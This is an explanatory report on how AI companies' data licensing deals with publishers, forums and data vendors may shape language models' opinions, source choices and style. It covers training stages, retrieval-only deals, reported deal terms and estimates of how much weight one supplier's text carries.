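# How commercial data licensing deals shape the values and behaviour of language models

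## What do AI companies buy, and where does it enter a model?

A large language model is a computer program trained on text to predict text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta turn these models into chatbots, and a chatbot's answers depend largely on the data its maker trained it on. Much of that data comes from the open web, where programs called crawlers copy pages without payment. AI companies also buy two quite different kinds of data.

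Publishers, forums and online platforms sell access to text that already exists. In May 2025, for instance, the New York Times agreed to let Amazon use its news articles, its recipes and The Athletic's sports coverage, as Axios reported in *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). Data vendors sell human judgements, made to order, about what a good answer looks like. They recruit and manage people, known as raters, who write example answers, compare answers or grade them. For example, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, says that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the model, and that experienced professionals helped to produce examples of real office work. In this report, "supplier" means either kind of seller, and an AI company's "partner" is a publisher, forum or platform that has signed a deal with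 it.

What a purchase can change depends on the stage at which the data goes in.

### From raw text to assistant

During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model. Tokens are the units of text a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over many repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and associations, such as which names go with which events and which adjectives go with which politicians. Licensed articles can enter at this stage, along with all the other text, and can change the facts and associations the model learns.

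Mid-training continues the same exercise on text that the developer has selected more carefully. The term has no settled definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that blends general text with specialised material such as code and mathematics. The amount of text used varies considerably. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data for every stage of its Olmo models, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for mid-training, less than a fiftieth as much. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives 8 trillion and 1 trillion for Nvidia's Nemotron-4.

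Licensed text may matter more at this stage than its volume suggests, because this is when the developer chooses what to give extra weight. Companies rarely disclose where in training they use the text they pay for, but Apple once did. Apple (2024) trained its server model on 6.3 trillion tokens, then on another trillion with less bulk web text and more code and mathematics, and then on 100 billion tokens of longer passages. It added the articles it had licensed from publishers only after the first 6.3 trillion. Apple's reason was that publishers' archives are a good source of long, well-written documents. Each licensed article was therefore part of a mix of 1.1 trillion tokens instead of 7.4 trillion. Apple did not disclose how many of those tokens came from publishers, and a year later Apple (2025) again listed licensed publisher data among its sources without naming the stage. This one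 example from 2024 shows that licensed text is sometimes added late, but not that this is common practice.

After these stages, a model continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The developer then turns to preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers a person judged better. Developers may use these data to tune the model directly or to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. In reinforcement learning, the assistant model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Purchased human judgement enters during post-training and can change the model's manner and values, including how long its answers are, when it refuses and whether it contradicts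 the user.

The buyer also influences raters' judgements. Apple had annotators rank two responses to the same prompt and grade single responses for safety, factuality, presentation and how well they followed instructions. It stressed "Apple values and standards" throughout. A rating therefore reflects both the rater's own preferences and the client's standards. Some post-training data comes from models instead of raters. OpenAI used its earlier models to generate some of the training examples for GPT-6 Astra, and much of the material that Ettinger and colleagues used to teach Olmo 3 to reason was also synthetic.

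*Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through post-training and found that their values came mostly from the example answers. The models took on the mix of stances in those answers and kept it through the later steps. Preference training on widely used datasets barely changed these values, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed much the same ones. When the researchers built artificial pairs with a wide gap in values, preference training could override what the models had learned from the examples. So a vendor that writes example answers is better placed to shape a model's values than one that only ranks answers, unless the answers it ranks differ sharply in values.

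### When a user asks a question

After training, a model's weights stay fixed until the company trains it again, so the chatbot needs another way to get later news. If a user asks about yesterday's election, the system runs a search, fetches some pages and gives the model their text along with the question. The model uses both to write its answer. Engineers call this retrieval, and publishers often call it grounding. The model can use the fetched text during that conversation, but the text does not change its weights.

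A deal that covers only this use therefore cannot alter the weights. The clearest example is the contract that the French news agency AFP signed with Mistral, a French AI company, in January 2025. It gave Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, access to some 38 million AFP articles going back to 1983, and Mistral agreed not to train on them. According to International Business Times, Mistral's founder, Arthur Mensch, described the archive as a module that plugs into the system and that Mistral can disconnect when the contract expires.

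While the contract with AFP runs, people who ask Le Chat about current events read answers built on AFP's choice of stories and, to some degree, its choice of words. If an agency writes "militants" where a rival would write "terrorists", the answer may repeat that word. This influence can reach every reader of a chatbot, but testing the model without access to the agency's stories would not detect it.

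Text from a partner's article could still reach the weights by one indirect path. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' settings, and those conversations can contain sentences from the article. OpenAI does not state whether it filters them out, so any such effect is conjecture.

### Three permissions in one contract

A contract can grant permission to train on text, to fetch it when a user asks something, and to display it as a quotation, a summary or a link. Contracts often bundle fetching and displaying into a single retrieval and display licence, but a chatbot fetches far more than it shows. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, cites research by AirOps, covering more than 548,000 pages, in which only about 15 per cent of what ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its final answers. He warns against treating the remainder as worthless. He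 also cites a study of 1.4 million prompts which found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit to understand a topic but rarely credits it, an influence that a count of visible links would miss.

Some contracts now price different uses separately. Under a collective licence that Yahoo took up in November 2026, publishers' shares depend on whether the AI product used their content for grounding, retrieval or display, and whether it credited them, according to a passage quoted in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026).

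It is often hard for outsiders to tell which permissions a deal contains. The New York Times's release on its deal with Amazon, quoted by PYMNTS in *NY Times Inks AI Licensing Agreement With Amazon*, explicitly covers both displaying summaries and short excerpts and training Amazon's own models. The announcement of the Washington Post's partnership with OpenAI, reposted by OpenAI (2025), lists summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT but does not mention training, though the contract may still allow it. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, writes that Meta signed seven deals in December 2025 to incorporate publishers' content into its model Llama, which could equally mean training or retrieval, and that the partners have disclosed little about how the deals work. Simon (2024) complained in *We need clarity about the deals between AI companies and news publishers*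 that outsiders know little beyond press releases and occasional remarks in the trade press, which is still mostly true two years later.

Many early deals covered training, often for a lump sum, whereas newer ones tend to pay by use for retrieval, as Digiday explains in *WTF is AI ‘grounding’ licensing*. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, also sees training fading from them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). However, Google was reportedly seeking broader permissions from publishers in June 2026, including for training, as MediaPost wrote in *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026). If most new money buys retrieval, a recent publisher deal is more likely to affect the sources a chatbot shows than the model's own opinions.

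### Four kinds of behaviour

A model's opinions are the positions it takes, or leans towards, on divisive questions such as immigration or abortion. Researchers usually measure them by asking the same question many times and in many wordings. If a supplier's text shifts a model's opinions, it does so through the model's weights or through the pages the model has just read.

Choice of sources means which outlets a chatbot fetches, cites and treats as reliable. An outlet with more good articles on a subject should turn up more often. Source preference is a narrower and more suspect tendency to choose content, or treat it as reliable, because of the outlet named on it. To detect it, a researcher has to keep the content the same and change only the outlet's name.

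Style covers an answer's vocabulary, length, layout and tone, but not its content. Deference is how far a model gives way to the user. Some deference is helpful, as when a model shortens an answer on request. It becomes sycophancy when the model sacrifices accuracy to agree with or flatter the user. Post-training probably shapes both style and deference more than pretraining does, so data vendors are likely to influence them more than publishers are. However, a model can also pick up stylistic habits from the books and forums in its pretraining text.

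### What would have happened without the deal?

A deal shaped a model only if the model would have behaved differently had the parties not signed. The supplier's text can affect the model even if the deal did not, because the company might have obtained the same text anyway. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) lists Common Crawl, a public repository of copied web pages, among the company's sources. OpenAI also lists Common Crawl, and both companies run their own crawlers.

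A little arithmetic shows how far the two questions can come apart. Take some measurable behaviour, say the share of answers that favour a certain policy. The effect of the text is the difference between a model trained with it and a model trained without it. Let p₁ be the chance that the text enters training if the parties sign, and p₀ the chance that it enters if they do not. As long as the deal works only through training, and the text would carry the same weight either way, then on average

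effect of the deal = (p₁ − p₀) × effect of the text.

Suppose a newspaper's free articles had a 90 per cent chance (p₀) of entering the training data without a deal, and the contract makes their inclusion certain. The deal then accounts for a tenth of the articles' effect on the model. For an archive that existed only on paper, p₀ is close to zero and the deal accounts for nearly all of the effect.

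The assumption of equal weight may not hold for real contracts. A partner may deliver cleaner copies than a crawler can get, and a developer may save them for a later, smaller training stage, as Apple did. A deal can then change how much a text influences the model, even if the company already had that text.

OpenAI says its partnerships may include rights to display content and access to material that is not public, such as archives and metadata, but that it does not pursue them "solely for access to publicly available data". If this is accurate, the contract probably didn't add a partner's public articles to training, but it might have added the archive.

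When a company honours refusals, p₀ falls. Website owners can use a file named robots.txt to state what crawlers may copy, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say their crawlers respect such instructions, in Anthropic's case "where appropriate". A publisher that blocks crawlers therefore keeps its own pages out of the crawl, though quotations and reposts on other sites remain. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss open model whose developers removed text from sites that block AI crawlers. A developer that does this uses those sites' text only with permission, so the effect of a training deal is close to the effect of the text itself.

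An AI company could measure one supplier's effect by training the same model with and without that supplier's text. Academic groups have run smaller versions of that experiment with many publishers at once. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models of 1.5 billion weights trained with and without text from sites that had opted out of crawling. General knowledge was almost the same, but results in specialised fields such as biomedicine fell when the training data lacked the major publishers. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) compared Norwegian models of 7 billion weights trained with and without copyrighted text under publishers' control. Its core models all trained on about 256 billion tokens, so other text replaced the copyrighted works. That comparison is realistic because a developer who loses a supplier would train on other text instead.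 But a model's political opinions or tone can change even if its score on biomedicine stays the same.

When a company buys human judgement, p₀ for that exact data is practically zero, because nobody can scrape a rater's verdict before it has been commissioned. But a company that had not hired one vendor would most likely have hired another and given it the same instructions, or generated the examples with a model. The effect of choosing a particular vendor is therefore the difference between its raters and their replacements. If both groups follow the client's rulebook closely, that difference could be small even if the preference data as a whole change the model a great deal.

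## Which publishers, forums and platforms have sold data, and on what terms?

Nobody outside the industry knows how many licensing deals exist, and published totals differ because their compilers count different things. According to The Media Copilot, Rob Kelly had counted 99 deals by September 2026, ranging from a $100 million arrangement between the New York Times and Google to Yelp's new deal with OpenAI. *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker kept by the public relations firm Everything-PR, listed a little over 40 in late November 2026. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, keeps a list of similar length that runs to May 2026 and covers mostly news organisations, plus a couple of image libraries.

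A single entry can cover hundreds of outlets. The start-up ProRata signed up more than 500 publications for its search engine, and Google's pilot programme for news had over 400 by October 2026. According to Press Gazette, the first agreements in Google's pilot probably involved cash, but it does not call them licensing deals.

Prices are reported less often than the deals themselves. Everything-PR gives a dollar figure for about one deal in five, and the parties have not confirmed most of the terms it lists. Both reported prices for News Corp's deals come from the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. Quartz has compiled many of the reported figures.

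The table lists the main deals for text, with terms as reported by Press Gazette and Everything-PR. The last column gives the uses named in announcements or press reports, but a contract may permit others.

| Supplier and buyer | Date | Reported price | Uses named in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, OpenAI | July 2023 | Not disclosed | Training on the archive |
| Axel Springer, OpenAI | December 2023 | About $13 million a year for three years | Training; summaries with links |
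| Reddit, Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year (Reuters) | Training; search |
| Informa, Microsoft | May 2024 | Over $10 million, then three annual payments | Academic content to improve AI systems |
| News Corp, OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million in five years (Wall Street Journal) | Use in OpenAI's language models |
| Reddit, OpenAI | May 2024 | Not disclosed | Reddit posts, use not specified |
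| Stack Overflow, OpenAI | May 2024 | Not disclosed | Developer content, use not specified |
| The Guardian, OpenAI | February 2025 | Not disclosed | Summaries and extracts; no mention of training |
| Le Monde, Perplexity | May 2025 | Not disclosed | Answers with links; training excluded |
| New York Times, Amazon | May 2025 | $20 to 25 million a year (Wall Street Journal) | Training; summaries and excerpts |
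| CNN, Fox News and others, Meta | December 2025 | Not disclosed | Real-time content with links; training unclear |
| Reach, Amazon | March 2026 | By use, rate not disclosed | Amazon's Nova model; Alexa's answers |
| News Corp, Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years (Wall Street Journal) | Training; archive and new articles in Meta's chatbot |
| Associated Press, Anthropic | November 2026 | Not disclosed | Live election data with credit |

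### News publishers

News Corp's contract with OpenAI is the largest on record for a publisher. It averages about $50 million a year and covers papers as different as the Wall Street Journal, the Sun and the Australian. Most publishers get far less. According to Quartz, OpenAI pays the Financial Times $5 million to $10 million a year and the magazine group Dotdash Meredith, now People Inc., $16 million or more. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year to train on their work. Its first Indian partners, in September 2026, seem to have settled within that range, with about $5 million a year for the publisher of the Times of India and $3 million for the Indian Express Group, though neither has confirmed the sum.

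Publishers often receive more than cash. OpenAI financed four new local newsrooms for Axios, and Canada's Village Media received funding, technical help and credits for using OpenAI's models. Many partners also get access to OpenAI's technology to build products. Most contracts are secret, so it is hard to tell whether a reported price includes these benefits, and two deals with the same price may be worth quite different amounts.

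Deals also differ in the content they cover. The Financial Times let OpenAI use both free and paywalled articles for training and for answers, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild, Welt, Politico and Business Insider, also included paywalled articles in its deal. Crawlers are less likely to have already copied paywalled articles, so a deal that includes them is more likely to give the buyer new text.

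Meta is now one of the biggest buyers, though it only began signing publishers on a large scale in December 2025, a year after a deal with Reuters for its chatbot. Its latest deal is with Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and the New Yorker. Condé Nast's outgoing chief executive disclosed it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people, and Davies learned of it from two people familiar with the matter. Otherwise, even a deal with a publisher this large might have stayed private for some time.

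### Forums, books and research

Reddit is the most prominent forum to sell its users' posts. Press reports say Google pays it $60 million a year. Before its stock market listing in 2024, Reddit itself disclosed data licensing contracts totalling $203 million, with terms of two to three years. At the reported rate, a Google contract of that length would account for $120 million to $180 million of the total. Reddit's deal with OpenAI came after the listing. Reddit has since discussed new terms with both companies that would pay it more as its posts became more valuable to their answers.

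Data licensed from Reddit can include work first published elsewhere. Press Gazette points out that users copy news articles into their posts, so a newspaper's text may reach a model through Reddit even if the newspaper has refused every licensing offer.

Mumsnet, a British parenting forum with more than six billion words of posts, tried and failed to license them to OpenAI. Its founder, Justine Roberts, argued that the text was especially valuable because it could help counter the misogyny built into many models. By her account, OpenAI replied that it was more interested in data that is not easily accessible online, and Mumsnet began legal action in July 2024. Suppliers rarely promote their text for the values it might give a model. If Roberts's account is right, OpenAI cared more about whether it could get the text elsewhere.

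That preference helps academic publishers, which keep much of their material behind paywalls. Wiley made a $23 million AI deal with a technology company it did not name, then another deal worth $21 million. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million in AI revenue in 2024, including revenue from its deal with Microsoft. The book publisher HarperCollins signed a deal with Microsoft in November 2024, according to J.S. Held's *AI Content Licensing Deals for Textual Works*.

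In October 2026 six scientific publishers, including Sage and the BMJ group, agreed to supply more than 20 million papers to a middleman, the Swedish company Redpine, which gives AI firms access to data that is not public. Redpine must pay the publishers and the authors each time it uses a paper, according to Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026). Such a collection could influence several companies' products at once, and their users might never learn which middleman supplied it.

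Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors and book publishers about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work, to settle a legal claim. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, rightly distinguishes this settlement from the company's licensing.

### Platforms that keep their data in the family

Some platforms don't need to sell their data because their owners also develop AI models. In March 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, bought X (formerly Twitter), which Musk had taken over in late 2022. xAI can use posts from X without negotiating with an independent seller, so the data has no market price and there may be no public licensing announcement. Meta has a similar advantage with Facebook and Instagram, and Google with YouTube.

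This makes X difficult to cover in a study of licensing deals. Its posts could have a large effect on Grok, and a rival might find it hard to obtain the same material. But X would not appear in a list of contracts, and researchers cannot tell from ownership alone how many posts xAI uses or at what stage of training.

### Are training rights disappearing from new deals?

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, was among the first news organisations to sell data to AI companies, and its deals have shifted from training data towards live information. In July 2023 it licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI strikes deal with Associated Press to license archive of news stories* (2023). The deal let OpenAI train on stories going back to 1985. In January 2025 AP agreed to supply a live news feed for Google's chatbot, Gemini. It has also licensed its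 election data to OpenAI through 2029, according to MediaPost.

AP's latest customer is Anthropic, which had maintained that fair use, an exception in American copyright law, covered its use of publishers' work. Adweek reported the deal on 4 November 2026, the day after the American midterm elections, citing two people familiar with it. Accounts of Adweek's story differ on what Anthropic bought. Ehsan writes that the deal covered polling data for election night, and that Adweek did not mention results, calls of winners or AP's archive. 凤凰网's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), a Chinese account of the same story, describes Claude displaying live election results with credit to AP. Both accounts describe a right to display data, without mentioning training.

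Kelly's count also suggests a shift away from training. He found that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, whereas training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 per cent. Part of this decline may come from the change of measure, because a contract that was mainly about display but allowed some training would count towards the first figure and not the second.

Deal announcements have also come to say less about training. Digiday's *What The Washington Post’s deal with OpenAI says about the future* contrasts OpenAI's deals with Axel Springer and Time, which explicitly provided for training, with the later announcements by the Guardian and the Washington Post, which do not mention it. One reason may be legal. Aaron Rubin, a licensing lawyer, told Digiday that an AI company that pays for training data could seem to admit that it should have paid all along. A company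 facing copyright suits would then have a motive both to buy fewer training rights and to keep quiet about those it buys, so an announcement that omits training doesn't show whether the deal includes it.

When Digiday asked OpenAI whether the structure of its deals had changed, a spokesperson described a direct feed of partners' articles for display, and added that "post training" makes responses related to a publisher's content more accurate. This could mean that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to quote and summarise partners correctly, or that it trains the model on the articles themselves. Either way, a deal that the parties present as a search deal may involve some change to the model's weights.

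Several recent buyers have openly acquired training rights. Amazon bought them from the New York Times in 2025, and Everything-PR lists model training among the uses in News Corp's 2026 deal with Meta. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, told its staff that its content "supports" Amazon's Nova model as well as supplying answers for Alexa. Google's reported request for wider permissions in June 2026 also included training. Few publishers say outright that they have refused training rights, as Le Monde did with Perplexity and AFP did with Mistral.

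Licensing deals now put more emphasis on retrieval, but some still include training rights. Amazon and Meta, which started licensing data later than OpenAI, both bought these rights. A deal from 2025 or 2026 may therefore still let the buyer train a model on the data.

### From flat fees to payment by use

Payment terms are also shifting from flat fees towards payment for use, though not uniformly. Microsoft runs a marketplace where publishers earn money when AI products use their content, and its Copilot assistant was the first buyer. AP joined after People Inc. and USA Today Co., according to Digiday's *Associated Press deal cements Microsoft’s quiet rise in AI licensing*. Neil Vogel, who runs People Inc., called the arrangement "a la carte" and his company's OpenAI deal "all you can eat", according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*. A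 month later, People Inc. signed another flat deal, with Meta.

Google is testing a third method, in which it pays only when it judges that a publisher's content has contributed significantly to an AI answer (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). Participants see a monthly sum on a dashboard but no explanation of how Google calculated it. Google had approached at least dozens of publishers by September 2026, and the scheme appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones.

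Publishers that cannot get a deal alone can sell together. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade association with about 2,200 members, lets publishers opt into a licence with the AI company Bria, which shares revenue according to how often it uses their content. Digiday quotes the Alliance's head, Danielle Coffey, on the advantage of working from one template instead of negotiating each contract. The RSL Collective, a nonprofit, has been developing its own standard licence, and its founder told Digiday that royalties would probably be a percentage of revenue. Yahoo also has a collective licence, which pays more for some uses than others. Signing up does not guarantee an income. ProRata promises publishers half of its revenue but, as far as Kelly knew in September 2026, had not yet paid them.

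These payment schemes could affect which sources a chatbot retrieves. A company that pays a partner a flat fee can use more of its articles at no extra cost, while a company that pays per use has a reason to prefer a free source that is nearly as good. Partners paid per use might therefore appear less often than those paid a flat fee. This is conjecture, because none of the companies has disclosed whether its retrieval system takes such costs into account.

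### Which outlets have deals, and which do not?

A publisher's size matters most in determining whether it gets a deal and on what terms. The Reuters Institute observes that individual deals often involve large publishers, and Brookings describes confidential contracts of this kind as the most visible tier of the market. Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025) found several dozen publishers with licensing or revenue-sharing agreements, while most news organisations were "watching from the sidelines". Collective licences and Google's pilots have since included many smaller titles, usually on terms those titles did not set. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are worst off, because large ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want people to discover them.

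Most of the named partners are English-language publishers. OpenAI also has French, Spanish, German, Italian, Norwegian and Swedish partners, and since May 2026 the Brazilian newspaper Folha. Press Gazette's list names no newspaper based in Africa or the Arab world. AFP does supply Mistral with text in six languages, including Arabic, but a news agency's Arabic service offers a narrower range of opinion than newspapers from the Arab world would.

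The signed outlets are more varied politically. Meta's first large group of partners included Fox News, the Daily Caller and the Washington Examiner on the right, along with CNN and Le Monde. OpenAI has deals with the Guardian, El País and Vox on the left, and with News Corp's papers, Bild, Welt and, since November 2026, Le Figaro on the right. Its right-leaning partners in the United States are mostly News Corp titles such as the New York Post.

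Several of the smaller American outlets that have sued OpenAI lean left, among them The Intercept, Raw Story, AlterNet and the publisher of Mother Jones. The other plaintiffs do not fit that pattern. They include regional dailies owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital and Canada's Postmedia, whose best-known paper, the National Post, is conservative. These labels are rough, and counting outlets gives a small website the same weight as a national newspaper. Weighting by money gives a different result, because News Corp's $50 million a year equals ten to fifty of the contracts OpenAI was offering other publishers in 2024. Weighting by the amount of text each partner supplies would be most useful, but the buyers do not publish those amounts.

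Even a clear political tilt among partners would not prove that a model's training data has the same tilt, because the model may also be trained on unlicensed articles. The Intercept and Raw Story sued OpenAI, alleging that it trained on their articles without a licence. The list of partners may matter more for retrieval, because a publisher that successfully blocks a company's crawlers can keep its new articles out of that company's answers. According to 凤凰网, some publishers blocked Anthropic's crawlers to force the company to negotiate, and Claude struggled with questions about recent events because it lacked publishers' latest articles.

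Some outlets both sign deals and sue, so sorting them into two groups is also misleading. The New York Times licenses its work to Amazon while suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The Guardian, The Atlantic, Vox Media and Condé Nast all have deals with OpenAI, and all joined a lawsuit against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Folha sued OpenAI in August 2025 and became its partner nine months later. A researcher comparing partners with other outlets therefore has to do so separately for each chatbot and check the dates. The overlaps are useful because they let the researcher compare how the same newspaper is treated by a company it partners with and one it opposes.

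### What the contracts keep private

Deal announcements usually name the publications covered but not the sections. News Corp listed the Wall Street Journal but did not say whether OpenAI receives its opinion pages, which are well to the right of its news reporting. The New York Times and Amazon describe their deal as covering "editorial content", but publishers commonly use that phrase for everything other than advertising, so it doesn't settle whether opinion pieces are included. Newspapers may also lack the right to license some of what they print, such as agency copy and articles by outside contributors. These details could matter a good deal for a model's political opinions, because a year of news reports and a year of columns from the same paper may push the model in different directions.

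Outsiders cannot tell whether any contract limits how a chatbot describes a partner. Some agreements do constrain answers in other ways. Informa's deal with Microsoft restricts how much text Copilot and Microsoft's other products may reproduce word for word, and many publishers secured credit and links. The Atlantic announced that it would help shape how OpenAI's products present news. Kristin Heitmann, AP's chief revenue officer, wanted AP to be included in Microsoft's discussions so that it could "object when we need to object". OpenAI's Preferred Publisher Program offered partners more prominent placement, which is different from describing them favourably. None of the announcements on Press Gazette's list mentions a promise to speak well of a partner or avoid criticising one. That is weak evidence that no such promise exists, because neither side would have much reason to advertise it.

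The public also knows little about what happens when a deal ends. If Axel Springer's contract with OpenAI runs for three years from December 2023, it expires in December 2026. Mistral can disconnect AFP's archive when their contract runs out, but OpenAI cannot simply remove a newspaper's articles from a model that has trained on them. It is unclear from the published terms whether a buyer must then withdraw such models, or may keep them and only has to leave the former partner's articles out of the next one.

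## How much can one supplier's text weigh in a model trained on trillions of words?

Even a large newspaper archive is tiny beside the trillions of tokens used to train a modern language model, so any one supplier's text carries little weight in the corpus as a whole. Size is a much weaker reason to dismiss the influence of licensing deals on the later stages of training, or on subjects that few other people write about.

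Suppose a publisher licenses 20 million articles of 700 tokens each, or 14 billion tokens in total, to a company that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens. These figures and those in the table are assumptions, because commercial developers keep the real ones secret.

| What happens to the archive | Calculation | Archive's share |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees each article once | 14 billion of 15 trillion tokens | 0.09% of the run |
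| The model sees each article four times | 56 billion of 15 trillion tokens | 0.37% of the run |
| 2 billion of its tokens go into mid-training | 2 billion of 100 billion tokens | 2% of that stage |
| The publisher covers one institution closely | 100,000 of 1 million documents | 10% of the text on that institution |

If the archive is used once in training, its share of the text is about the same as Wikipedia's. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1 per cent of the tokens for the Olmo 2 models. Repeating the archive raises its share somewhat, but its weight increases far more if it is used late in training and covers a narrow subject.

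Published figures allow the same calculation for one real licence. The Dutch research institute TNO and its partners are building GPT-NL, a publicly funded language model. An agreement with the trade association of private Dutch news publishers and the news agency ANP gave the project access to over 20 billion tokens, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). A presentation by GPT-NL (2026) puts the whole pretraining set at about 540 billion tokens. If all the licensed news was used, it made up roughly 4 per cent of the pretraining text.

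Its share of the Dutch text was far higher. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 billion Dutch tokens from public sources, so about a third of GPT-NL's Dutch training text probably came from this agreement. The same articles would make up 0.13 per cent of a training run of 15 trillion tokens. Outsiders may soon be able to check these estimates, because TNO promises in *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) to publish metadata on the copyrighted material.

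### Repetition

Developers often repeat the text they like best during training. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages by topic and quality, threw out the worst and repeated the best up to seven times. They set a limit because extra copies soon add little.

A newspaper archive would not necessarily benefit from this quality filter. The filter's examples of good text came from question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations, and the final mix was weighted towards science and software. A developer who wanted to repeat licensed news might have to override such a filter.

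Some developers train on their entire dataset more than once. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained for four passes over the same 570 billion tokens, and GPT-NL was trained for three passes over its data. This doesn't increase any source's share of the training data, but the model is trained on each fact more often.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found that repetition matters a good deal. They added 80 million tokens of text to a training set of 100 billion, a share of 0.08 per cent, which is close to the archive's share in the example. Some passages appeared once and others up to 256 times. After 16 copies of a biography, a model with 8 billion weights could fill in a missing personal detail almost every time, provided the question supplied most of the others. The model recalled the same passages less well when they were diluted in 500 billion tokens,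 and a training set of 15 trillion would dilute them another thirtyfold. However, larger models needed fewer copies, which counteracts the effect of dilution.

Gu and colleagues offer the best support for the objection. They mixed invented biographies with web text and found that models learned almost nothing from the biographies when their share of the text fell below a threshold. A model with 410 million weights got nearly every fact wrong when biographies made up 30 per cent of its training text, and about 80 per cent right when they made up 40 per cent. At 20 per cent, longer training did not help, even after each biography had appeared in training some 200 times. They attribute this to a small model's limited capacity, which training devotes to whatever reduces errors most, often the general web text.

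The threshold fell as the models grew, so it is probably much lower for commercial models, though the largest model Gu and colleagues tested had only 6.9 billion weights. They also found that they could get around the threshold by discarding some of the biographies so that the rest appeared more often. By the same logic, a supplier whose text repeats the same points should influence a model more than one whose text spreads as many tokens over scattered topics.

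A newspaper's house style may have a similar effect. If its style guide prescribes one name for a disputed territory, that name will appear in thousands of articles, even if the developer includes each article only once. But these experiments tested facts and passages, so this is conjecture.

### Late placement

Olmo 3's mid-training mix shows how much a late training stage can increase the weight of one source. Ettinger and colleagues used a language model to rewrite discussions from academic parts of Reddit as multiple-choice questions. These questions made up 5.9 per cent of the mix, but only about 0.1 per cent of all the training data used before post-training. In a trial run of 10 billion tokens, replacing half of the web text with these questions raised the score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, by 3 points. The rewriting probably removed most of Reddit's tone and opinions,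 so the model may have gained knowledge from Reddit users without adopting their manner.

These late mixes are mostly other kinds of text. Maths, code, questions and answers, worked reasoning and example instructions make up about two thirds of Olmo 3's. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a final phase with much more code and maths, no lower-quality web text and extra weight for German. *Jais 2* (2026), on an Arabic-centred family of models, reports that small trial models scored better when Arabic, English web text and maths had more weight in the last tenth of training. Apple did save its licensed articles for the later stages, but other developers won't necessarily include news there.

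Models tend to retain text better when it appears late in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted their passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them. When they inserted the passages only in the last quarter, the model retained more than a model given the same passages throughout training.

Text that arrives at the very end of training can have little effect, though, because the adjustments to the model's weights usually shrink as a run closes and may be close to zero by then. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) trained ten copies of a small model, each with the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. In one set of runs, the adjustments shrank to a hundredth of their size after 70 per cent of training, and the code-rich text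 helped most when it came before that drop.

The Norwegian researchers who compared models with and without copyrighted text also took the model trained without the publishers' books and newspapers and added the newspapers late, in a further round of training. The newspapers contained only about 9 billion of the 26 billion words that publishers controlled, but they raised the model's average score by 6.4 per cent, according to *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. Training a model on both the books and the newspapers throughout raised the score by 6.7 per cent. Extra training cannot be the whole explanation, because a further round on fiction lowered the score by 1.4 per cent. These tests measured skills such as summarising and reading comprehension, not opinions.

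### Small subjects and small languages

What a model learns about a town council depends mostly on the documents that mention the council. Trillions of tokens about cookery and software have little bearing on it. If a supplier provides s documents on a subject, everyone else provides n, and the model sees the supplier's documents k times and the others once, then

supplier's share of the subject = ks ÷ (ks + n).

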